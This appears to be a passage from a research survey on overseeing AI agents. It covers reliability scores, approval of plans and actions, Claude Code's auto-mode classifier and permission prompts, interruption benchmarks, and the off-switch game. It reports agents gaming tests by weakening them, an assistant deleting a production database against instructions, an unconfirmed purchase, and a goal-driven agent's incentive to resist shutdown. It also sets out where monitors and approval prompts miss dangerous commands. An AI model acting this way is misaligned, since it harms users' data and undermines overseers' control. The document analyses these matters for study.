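| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
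| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.5 was almost four times as accurate as Claude 3 Haiku but only slightly more consistent, because Haiku failed so consistently. The paper describes five runs of each task, but the accuracies in the table fit three runs of 26 tasks. If there were three runs, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Haiku on seven. These differences are too small to establish which model is the most consistent, but the number of tasks with mixed results barely changed despite a large gain in accuracy.

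An agent that always claimed to be certain would get a calibration score equal to its accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash both scored almost exactly that, with discrimination close to guessing. The improvement in calibration from 0.60 to 0.81 between the two models may therefore come entirely from higher accuracy, without the newer model being any better at identifying its failures. GPT-5.5's calibration was well above its accuracy, so it must have expressed some doubt, and that doubt was somewhat informative.

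On GAIA, the newer of the same two Gemini models had better calibration than the older one (0.79 versus 0.63) but worse discrimination (0.57 versus 0.77). It made far fewer mistakes, with an accuracy of 79 percent versus 47 percent, but its confidence was a worse guide to which tasks it got wrong. Other models also did worse on this more open-ended test than on the airline tasks. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench.

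Rewording the instructions could also change the result. When the researchers rephrased the GAIA tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69 percent of its accuracy and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88 percent. Tool failures had much less effect, with most models scoring close to 1 for coping with them, but that test was mild. The researchers' software made one in five tool calls fail, then automatically retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 percent chance of recovery on successive tries, so only about 2 percent of calls would have ended in an error that the agent had to handle.

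### How far reliability lags behind accuracy

The overall reliability score averages the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. Across the 15 models, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranged from 17 to 80 percent. Reliability varied less partly because every model scored at least 0.84 for robustness, a third of the total, so even the least accurate agent had a high overall score, which left little room for higher ones. Predictability varied more, from 0.43 to 0.84, though part of that difference reflects better accuracy.

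The individual scores support the researchers' conclusion better than the total does. The researchers found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem. They also found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

Until agents almost never fail, their reliability needs to be measured separately from their accuracy, because two agents with the same accuracy can require very different amounts of supervision. Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. They accept this for an agent that never fails, since it is trivially consistent and can truthfully claim certainty, but reply that no current model is close to that on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making the tests harder.

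The scores also apply only to the agent tested, including its instructions and tools. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that whenever a developer changes the model, a prompt or a tool, the affected parts need retesting because the earlier evidence may no longer hold.

### Forecasts by a partner

In the teamwork framework of Johnson and colleagues, an agent is predictable if its partner can foresee what it will do. Rabanser and colleagues instead use predictability to mean whether the agent can judge how well it has done. An agent could be perfectly calibrated about whether it had completed its tasks and still complete them in ways that nobody expected.

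The consistency scores are closer to what predictability means in teamwork, but they compare an agent only with itself. An agent that always makes a failing software test pass by weakening the test would score 1 for consistency. A developer who expected it to repair the program would be surprised the first time but could predict it well after that. Consistency lets people learn what to expect from an agent, but it does not ensure that their first expectations are right.

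An explanation might fill this gap. To test this, a researcher can show someone an agent's decision and explanation, change the task, and ask what the agent will do now. Suppose an agent repairs a program and explains that it never edits tests because other developers rely on them. A reader would expect it to leave the next failing test alone, even if that test contained an obvious typo. If the agent edits the test anyway, the explanation led the reader to a wrong prediction. Researchers use the term "counterfactual simulatability" for how well an explanation helps people predict what an agent will do when the task changes. It differs from faithfulness because an explanation can omit part of what drove the decision and still support a correct prediction.

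A test of whether an explanation helps people predict an agent's choices on changed tasks needs a comparison group that sees the original decision without the explanation, because many of those choices are easy to guess. If people correctly predict 60 percent of the choices without the explanation and 70 percent with it, the explanation has cut their errors by a quarter, from 40 percent to 30 percent. The changes to the task must also be large enough that the agent might act differently.

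Inconsistency limits how well any explanation can help people predict an agent's behavior. If an agent edits the test in 80 percent of identical runs, even the best possible forecaster will be wrong about a fifth of them. Anwar and colleagues used training that rewarded reasoning for making an output easier to predict, but the prediction concerned the same question the reasoning addressed. Someone deciding whether to delegate a new task needs a forecast about a different question.

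### Nurses with correct and misleading predictions

People's ability to foresee a machine's errors also depends on how its output affects their judgment. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods studied this in hospital care, in an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Woods is one of the researchers behind the theory of joint activity.

The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care and rated how concerned they were about the patient. They did better the more concern they showed for patients who were heading for an emergency and the less they showed for the others. They always had the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and they worked under four conditions:

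- No help from AI.
- A percentage from an algorithm, showing how likely the patient was to need emergency care.
- Annotations from the algorithm that highlighted relevant data.
- Both the percentage and the annotations.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account, reports that participants performed 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. These percentages measure the change in how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases. A fall of 100 percent would mean that they could no longer distinguish them at all, and a larger fall would mean that they were more worried about the other patients than about those with emergencies.

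Some of the misleading predictions came in cases that participants handled easily without help. The annotations could have exposed the error, because they sometimes highlighted data that did not support the prediction. But showing them alongside the percentage made no significant difference. In Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo said that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed whatever effect the annotations had. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants were still assessing the patients rather than simply leaving the decision to the algorithm, but did not reliably recognize when the prediction was wrong.

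Rabanser and colleagues argue that moderate reliability may be enough for an agent whose work a person reviews, because the person will filter out its mistakes. The nursing study casts doubt on this, because its participants were in the reviewer's position, with the relevant data in front of them, and wrong predictions still made their judgment worse. Most were students, and they assessed recorded cases on a screen with no patient to examine, so nurses on a ward might be misled less by a bad prediction. A user who reviews an AI agent's work may also have more time, or may be able to test whether the work is correct.

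### Testing people and machines together

Morey, Rayo and Woods conclude that developers should test a machine together with the people who will use it. Their method, Joint Activity Testing, measures how people perform over a range of increasingly difficult cases, including ones where the machine does well, moderately and badly. The researchers look at these cases separately, because an average across them can hide a rare disaster.

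As a rough calculation with their figures, suppose a hospital's algorithm helps nurses as much as in the best cases 90 percent of the time and misleads them as much as in the worst cases the other 10 percent. If we take the middle of each range, performance would improve by 60 percent in the good cases and fall by 108 percent in the bad ones. The average gain would be 43 percent (0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108). The hospital might well buy the algorithm, although one patient in ten would get a much worse assessment than from a nurse working alone.

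Joint tests also have to measure performance directly, since people's impressions can be wrong. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20 percent faster.

The researchers admit that their method is slow, expensive and demanding. The Ohio State experiment was unusually large, as most of the laboratory's studies have had 20 to 30 participants. The researchers have an interest in promoting a method they developed, but the nursing result supports it, because testing the algorithm alone would have missed how it impaired people's judgment. The tests by Rabanser and colleagues involved no people, and software played even the airline's customers. A joint test of a coding agent would give developers some tasks the agent does well and others it gets subtly wrong, then record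 whether the developers foresaw or caught the errors.

The laboratory's first design principle for machines that work with people is that a machine should reveal how its picture of the situation is wrong, even when it has not detected the error. One way to do this is to show people the data the machine used, so they can notice what it missed. The annotations did something similar but had little effect beside a bold prediction, so the principle is evidently hard to put into practice.

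### When surprise is useful

A very capable agent should sometimes do things its user did not foresee, because if the user could predict every step, the agent would add only speed. Rabanser and colleagues partly agree. They note that a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time, and that an agent that tries different routes may adapt better to obstacles. They suggest leaving consistency of route out of the score when variety is useful.

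But the objection applies much less to surprises about scope or side effects than to surprises about method. Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up a slow monthly report. If the agent sorts the data in a way the developer had never considered, the developer gets a faster report and can check that the figures match the old ones. If it gets the same speed by deleting old records, the developer loses data they never asked it to remove. Rabanser and colleagues cite real cases of this kind, including Replit's AI assistant deleting a production database despite instructions forbidding it and OpenAI's Operator making a purchase without the user's confirmation.

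More capable agents do not necessarily follow rules more often. An older model, GPT-4o, checked the airline conversations for violations such as unauthorized changes, skipped identity checks and incorrect refunds. GPT-5.5 succeeded at far more tasks than GPT-5.2, but it completed 94 percent of its runs without a violation, compared with 95 percent for GPT-5.2. Gemini Flash did improve, from 86 percent in version 2.5 to 97 percent in version 3.5. A more capable model has more ways to reach a goal, including ways that break rules, so developers have to work on compliance separately.

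An unexpected method can still cause trouble when someone else's work depends on it. In the convoy, Alice can't take a shortcut that Bob is unable to follow. If two developers and an agent are editing the same program, one of them may ruin hours of the others' work by reorganizing the files, even if the new layout is better. Whether a change counts as a method or a side effect also depends on who is affected. A faster version of a shared component is a method to the person who asked for it, but an unannounced change to everyone else who uses it.

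A user therefore most needs to foresee what the agent will leave alone. If the agent can read the records but has no permission to delete them, the developer with the slow report does not have to predict the new sorting method. This limit works even if the agent's explanation was misleading or its confidence was misplaced, but it also rules out any good solution that requires deleting records.

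## Approving an AI agent's plans and actions

A developer who doesn't want an agent to delete old records can deny it permission or ask to see and approve what it intends to do. Approval can apply to the agent's whole plan or to each tool call. Either way, the person gets a preview, which serves observability and predictability, and a veto, which serves directability. How much control this gives depends on whether people notice what is wrong with the plan or action.

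### Plans that people repaired and damaged

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people carry out six everyday tasks with an AI agent in a simulation. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each step into one action. One group could edit the plan, another could check and correct each action, a third could do both, and the rest could do neither.

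The agent's plan was flawed in three of the six tasks and correct in the rest. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5, both as the agent wrote it and as participants left it. The table gives the average ratings and the share of final results that were correct. For the two groups that could edit the plans, the average ratings appear as a range.

| Task | Agent's plan | Plan after editing | Correct: no involvement | Correct: actions only | Correct: plan only | Correct: both |
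|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

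In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into a single step, and the agent always skipped one because it took only one action per step. Participants who could edit the plan only had to split the step to fix this, but about nine in ten still ended up with the wrong result. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and participants who edited it made it worse. Both effects were statistically significant.

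Checking individual actions helped most with the trip task, where the agent had a good plan but tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Across all six tasks, people who could change both the plan and the actions got 56 percent right, compared with 54 percent for those who could change neither, not a significant difference. Being involved also made the work more demanding and people less confident.

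The researchers had expected that editing a plan would at least help people judge when to trust it. They counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a lower-rated one. By this measure, trust was calibrated in 50 or 51 percent of cases in every group, and in no more than 27 percent in any group on the three flawed plans. The measure is somewhat unfair to the participants. The credit card plan was rated only 3, but it led to the correct result 78 percent of the time when nobody intervened, so people who trusted it were usually right. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing people's trust in the agent's execution with the actual result. Editing showed no benefit there either, with trust calibrated in 64 to 66 percent of cases in every group.

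The success rates are weak evidence about current agents, because GPT-3.5 is several years old and current agents would be unlikely to lose half of a currency order. The participants' behavior may be better evidence. The plans were orderly and seemed complete, and one participant admitted, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." As agents get better at planning, fewer plans will have flaws for people to fix, and more will be good plans that editing could damage. Editing could therefore become less useful unless people also get better at recognizing which plans to leave alone.

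Participants in the experiment also could not return to the plan once the agent had started. Someone who noticed the missing transaction at that point could not add a step, much like IHMC's operator, who could not edit the script.

### Planning together with an agent

In some newer systems, the user and the agent work out a plan together before the agent starts, which is called co-planning. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe *Magentic-UI*, a Microsoft prototype that browses the web, writes code and handles files. After accepting the plan, the user can still interrupt, take over the browser or change later steps. The system also asks for approval before actions that may be irreversible. Its developers marked each type of action as always, sometimes or never irreversible, and a language model judges those marked "sometimes".

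Twelve people tried the prototype for an hour each. They often edited the plans, usually to add personal preferences. An agent cannot know these preferences however well it plans, so an editable plan may be worth having even if people rarely find mistakes in it. Half of the participants saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, although several wanted to approve payments. Four wanted a third option besides accepting or rejecting an action. With only those two options, a person can stop the agent but cannot tell it what to do instead. This provides only part of directability as Johnson and colleagues define it.

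Mozannar and colleagues also tested the system with a language model playing the user. When this simulated user had a human-written solution plan for each of 162 questions, the share answered correctly rose from 30.3 to 51.9 percent, although the agent asked for help in only 10 percent of tasks. In another 18 percent, the agent gave no final answer and the simulated user supplied one. The result suggests how much a user's knowledge could help. But real users, unlike the simulated one, get tired and bored, so they may not contribute it as reliably.

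*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined what people missed, apparently in the same 12 sessions. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six users noticed. Users could not have caught this error by reviewing the plan, because the agent made it while carrying out a sensible step.

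In a follow-up, 12 people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They caught 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who missed an error often said the process looked reasonable. The questions differed between the summaries, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

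The researchers then built an interface around such a list and tested it on 12 other people. Accuracy was 77 percent, compared with 73 percent for the original interface, a difference of two answers out of 48. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. These participants were checking finished work and could consult screenshots, whereas someone who approves a plan in advance has only the process to judge by.

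Better editing tools did not clearly help either. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces AMBIPOM, which draws a plan as a diagram of connected steps. Thirteen people each corrected faulty plans for eight questions, four with a basic version and four with a version that could also rewrite a selected part of the plan or merge and split steps automatically. They answered 71 percent of the questions correctly with the basic version and 63 percent with the richer one. This is a difference of only four answers out of 52, but it gives no sign of the improvement the researchers had expected. Participants did find editing the diagram less demanding with the richer version, rating the mental effort at 3.9 out of 7 instead of 4.4.

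Ten of the 13 people preferred to inspect and clean up a plan before running it. But sessions lasted between 70 minutes and almost three hours, and while people verified intermediate results early in a session, they later accepted results that looked plausible.

People still need to check an agent's output after agreeing on a plan with it. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts the shared plan inside a scientist's own document, where the scientist and the agent can each take on steps. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, Cocoa's users spent more time inspecting the agent's output than on any other kind of interaction.

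### Permission prompts

A permission prompt asks a person to approve one tool call before it runs. It is more specific than a plan because it shows the exact command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Long tasks can produce hundreds of these requests, and people who answer too many may start approving them without reading, which researchers call approval fatigue.

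*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to decide (a few reports fell into both groups). For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the script can contain any command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the more general point that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

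People do not report prompts that work, so these numbers do not measure how often prompts fail. They suggest, though, that showing fewer prompts would solve only part of the problem. A developer who reads every word of a request to run setup.py still does not know what the script will do, just as some pilots looked at the mode display without understanding what it meant for the airplane.

### A dangerous command in every session

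Before Anthropic made an alternative to permission prompts the default in Claude Code, it tested how closely people pay attention to the prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and approving the command did no harm.

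The alternative, auto mode, sends potentially risky tool calls to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. If a user asks the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a program, and the agent tries to delete branches on a shared server, the classifier should block it. The deletion can't be undone, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The agent then looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user.

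The testers refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, and the rest of the table can be calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
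| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If they had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, as attentively as in the experiment, the two together would have stopped 89.6 percent of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0 percent for the classifier alone.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. This looks like approval fatigue, although some of the decline may occur because testers who get through 50 prompts differ from those who don't. But fatigue cannot be the main reason for the low refusal rate, because about five out of six testers approved the command even early on.

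The setting probably explains some of this. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a destructive command. A developer whose company could lose its database has more reason to read the prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) noted in October that no study had looked at how developers understand individual requests from coding agents as they come up, so it is hard to say how many of the testers misread the command, never read it, or read it and did not care.

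Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and wanted to make auto mode the default. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a commentary also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11 percent of the commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. Outside firms have attacked the classifier, and it stopped most or all of their attempts.

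The classifier did less well on dangerous actions that Claude had taken or attempted in real work at Anthropic, missing about nine of 52 (17 percent). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. Commands that are dangerous on their face, like those in the experiment, may be easier for a classifier to catch than commands whose danger depends on what the user meant. The 52 cases cannot show whether people would have done better, since Anthropic had collected some of them because an employee refused the action.

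### How often to ask

People might review an agent's actions better if it asked for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire and finds that asking about every risky action can be less safe than asking about fewer of them. The figures from Anthropic's experiment allow a rough illustration. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls, one of which, at a random point, is dangerous, and the user refuses a dangerous command 17 percent of the time during the first 50 prompts and 5 percent after that.

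If the agent asks about every call, the user stops the dangerous one 8 percent of the time (0.25 × 17 + 0.75 × 5). If a filter instead passes on only the 20 calls that look riskiest, and the dangerous call is among them 90 percent of the time, the user stops it 15 percent of the time (0.9 × 17). Asking a tenth as often would nearly double the chance of stopping the dangerous call, but the user would still miss most dangerous commands, because people in the experiment missed most of them even when they were fresh. To do much better, the prompts would also have to get people to check more carefully, perhaps by being rare or by explaining the danger.

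### Approval in ordinary use

In real use, people approved 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely than individual actions.

A high approval rate proves little on its own. If one tool call in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected only to danger would approve 99.9 percent. People may also reject a plan to ask for changes, such as the preferences Magentic-UI's users added, so they may not have found errors in all of the two-fifths of Claude's plans that they rejected. In the experiment by He and colleagues, 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one, but they still overlooked most of the flaws. The difference between 3 and 39 percent suggests that people engage more with plans, but not that they judge them well.

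Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. The agent had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

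This comparison has several weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, so people in manual mode may have been doing riskier work. The grades came from a model, not from people who knew the projects. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, including three with serious harm that the system flagged. If the system flagged 50 sessions in manual mode and 125 in auto mode, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6 percent and 2.4 percent, even though the modes were equally harmful.

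By June 2026, a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks, and 62 percent of users had either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about certain commands. Auto mode adds protection for these users. It sets aside their broadest permissions, such as a rule that lets the agent run any Python program, so that the classifier checks those commands too.

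### Interruptions and questions

People who stop approving each action can still interrupt the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when it still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among users with about ten sessions. A turn is the work Claude does before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

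Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The figures are consistent with this account but do not prove it. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have supervised it differently from the start. Some of the increase in interruptions may also come from users who can no longer object by refusing a prompt, so they interrupt instead. People also interrupt for reasons other than preventing mistakes. They stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. It is also unclear from the interruption rate whether anyone was watching during the 91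 percent of turns without an interruption.

The agent also stopped of its own accord. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The reasons for its stops included:

- offering a choice between approaches (35 percent)
- gathering diagnostic information or test results (21 percent)
- clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13 percent)
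- requesting missing passwords or access (12 percent)
- getting approval before an action (11 percent)

Claude itself sorted these stops and interruptions into categories, because privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the sessions. Anthropic also cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. Like Fong's robot, an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. An agent's questions are still useful because they reach people who are not watching it work, and because people can give a more informative answer than yes or no when asked which approach to take.

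### The price of prompts

Approval prompts slow work down, especially when an agent stops and waits for someone who has turned to other work. Anthropic reports that among business customers that adopted auto mode, the people who used it shipped about 25 percent more pull requests (sets of changes that a developer proposes to add to a program).

This may overstate how much the prompts reduced developers' output. Developers who switch to auto mode may already be more productive, or have work that divides easily into many small changes. A count of pull requests also ignores their size and quality. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and small-team plans in August 2026 but left it optional for large companies for longer. Comparing how each group's output changed over those weeks would be a better test, because it would remove much of the bias from people choosing their own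 mode.

### More direction or less control

One reading of these findings is that people should stop approving single actions and instead direct agents through plans, boundaries and interruptions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) leans toward this reading. It finds that major agent platforms have moved beyond simple yes-or-no approval, and concludes that human oversight "shifts in form, rather than disappears" as users gain experience. That conclusion rests on Anthropic's usage data, so it is not independent support.

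On the other reading, a person who hands approval to a classifier has less control. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, which found that users often had to choose between repeated requests for approval and automated review whose workings they could not see. A user in auto mode may never learn which risky actions the classifier allowed, or why.

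Approval prompts seem to have protected the average user so little from dangerous commands that a good classifier is an improvement. Anthropic acknowledges, however, that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it recommends that people still review high-stakes changes themselves. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 12 auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Careful reviewers can switch back to prompts, but they have to know that they need to.

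People also direct an agent to get the result they want, not just to prevent harm. A classifier can block the deletion of a database, but it isn't meant to detect that the user would have preferred a different design. Reviewing a plan is a good way to express such preferences, and people do use it for this, but it is a poor way to catch errors because people trust plausible plans and many errors arise only when the agent carries them out.

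Boundaries don't require anyone's attention once they are in place. Willison prefers them for this reason, and wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. But people cannot always express what they want as a fixed limit. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules that developers write in ordinary language for Claude Code with the agent's built-in permission controls, and estimated that the controls could enforce at most about a sixth of the rules. For example, a permission rule can block a particular command or folder, but it cannot enforce "never commit secrets" because it does not inspect what a file contains. A language model can try to apply such a rule, but enforcement then depends on how the model interprets it.

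The classifier's mistakes suggest that human approval could be put to better use if an agent asked for it only when an action is dangerous and the user's consent is in doubt. In most of those mistakes, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to, which the user knows best. The agent could also explain what the action would destroy or expose. People might read a few such questions more carefully than hundreds of routine ones, but the experiment with 1,053 testers did not try this approach.

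Auto mode already returns some decisions to the user, since Claude Code goes back to asking for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then, the user may have been away for an hour and have to judge a risky command without having followed the work that led to it. Interrupting the agent can likewise replace the lost veto only while someone is watching, and one of auto mode's main attractions is that people can leave an agent to work alone for hours.

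## Interrupting and stopping an AI agent

A person who interrupts an AI agent may want to change its task, pause it or stop it for good. Suppose an assistant is organizing its user's week and has moved six of ten meetings when the user writes. If the message is "keep Thursday free", the assistant has to revise its plan and move any meeting it has already put on Thursday. If the user only wants a pause, the assistant has to keep track of where it stopped and of any replies from colleagues that arrive in the meantime. If the user cancels the task, the six meetings are still at their new times, and someone has to decide whether to leave them there.

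Stopping an agent is harder when an action is already under way. A simple stop only prevents the agent's next tool call. If the current call runs a script that sends 200 invitations, the script may keep sending them after the agent has stopped. Ending the script would prevent further invitations but not recall those already sent. Databases avoid half-finished work by grouping changes into transactions, which take effect either completely or not at all, but emails and purchases lack this protection. A stop can also remove the means of recovery, as the 737 MAX's cutout switches did.

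Mirsky and colleagues point out that handing a decision to a person does not work if they lack the context, time or expertise to make it. Someone who stops an agent halfway therefore needs to know what it has done and what is still running.

### New instructions partway through a task

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents respond when a user changes the task. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on five kinds of website, including a forum, a map and an online shop. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an opening request that differed from the real one and a later message correcting it. The researchers checked both by hand. They let the agent work on the opening request alone and counted its actions, then replayed the run and inserted the correction 60 percent of the way through.

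The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.5 achieved what the user finally wanted, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Interruption | What the later message does | Success without the message | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Supplies a missing requirement | 13% | 55% |
| Revision | Corrects a mistake | 2% | 54% |
| Retraction | Drops an unnecessary condition | 30% | 52% |

The main measure is the share of tasks that the agent completes within k actions after the interruption:

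success within k actions = tasks completed in k or fewer actions after the message ÷ all tasks

When the message added a requirement, Opus completed about 50 percent of the tasks within ten actions and 55 percent within thirty. The other models' results also leveled off after about ten actions, so giving an agent more time to adapt rarely helped.

The researchers also interrupted each task three times, mixing the three kinds of interruption, so that the agent had the complete request only after the last message. The next table compares those results with the ones for a single addition. Tokens are the pieces of text a model produces, and the extra tokens are relative to a run in which the message never came.

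| Model | Success after one addition | Extra tokens per task | Success after three mixed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 138 (8%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 671 (22%) | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 1,699 (44%) | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 186 (20%) | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 26% | 38 (13%) | 24% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23% | 89 (3%) | 14% |

On average, an added requirement changed the number of actions by less than one, so most of the extra work was additional text. About 93 percent of Haiku's extra tokens went into tasks that it failed with or without the message. When an agent succeeded either way, the message added little work, which suggests that the agent built on what it had already done rather than starting again.

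Success generally rose with each of the three messages. Opus went from 5 percent with no messages to 21, 36 and 42 percent. Each message supplied something the task required, so the rise does not show that frequent interruptions are good for an agent. Comparing one message with three is more informative, because the agent ends up with the complete request for the same 165 tasks in both cases. Opus, DeepSeek and Mistral did clearly worse when the changes came in three messages instead of one, while Haiku and Sonnet did about equally well.

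Zou and colleagues conclude that handling interruptions is still a bottleneck for agents. Their figures cannot establish this because no agent received the complete request at the start. Opus failed 45 percent of the tasks, perhaps mainly because the websites were difficult to use. Individual runs give clearer evidence of trouble with the interruption itself. In one failed run, the user asked whether walking or driving to Carnegie Mellon University would take longer, and by how much. After the agent had filled in a starting point and requested directions, the user added that the trip should start from a place called Randyland. The agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route. An agent can acknowledge a correction without carrying it out, and a user who saw only the acknowledgment would think the correction had worked.

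Newer models have replaced all six, and they apparently have no published scores on this benchmark. The benchmark was also fairly easy, since its messages never invalidated the agent's earlier work. It did not test pausing or stopping.

### The off-switch game

An agent that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to resist being stopped, even without a survival instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to remove this incentive by adjusting the agent's goal, but they could at best make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

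Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which an agent would positively want to keep the switch working. Their game has a robot and a person. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It has an action in mind, worth U to the person, and can do one of three things:

- act immediately, bypassing the person, which yields U
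- switch itself off, which yields 0
- defer, by announcing the action and letting the person allow it or press the off switch

Suppose the robot thinks the action has an 80 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20. The table shows the expected value of each choice. The last two rows use the rate at which testers refused dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, 13.6 percent.

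| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 | 8 |
| Defer to a judge who allows every good action but stops only 13.6% of bad ones | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.864 × 20 | 4.54 |
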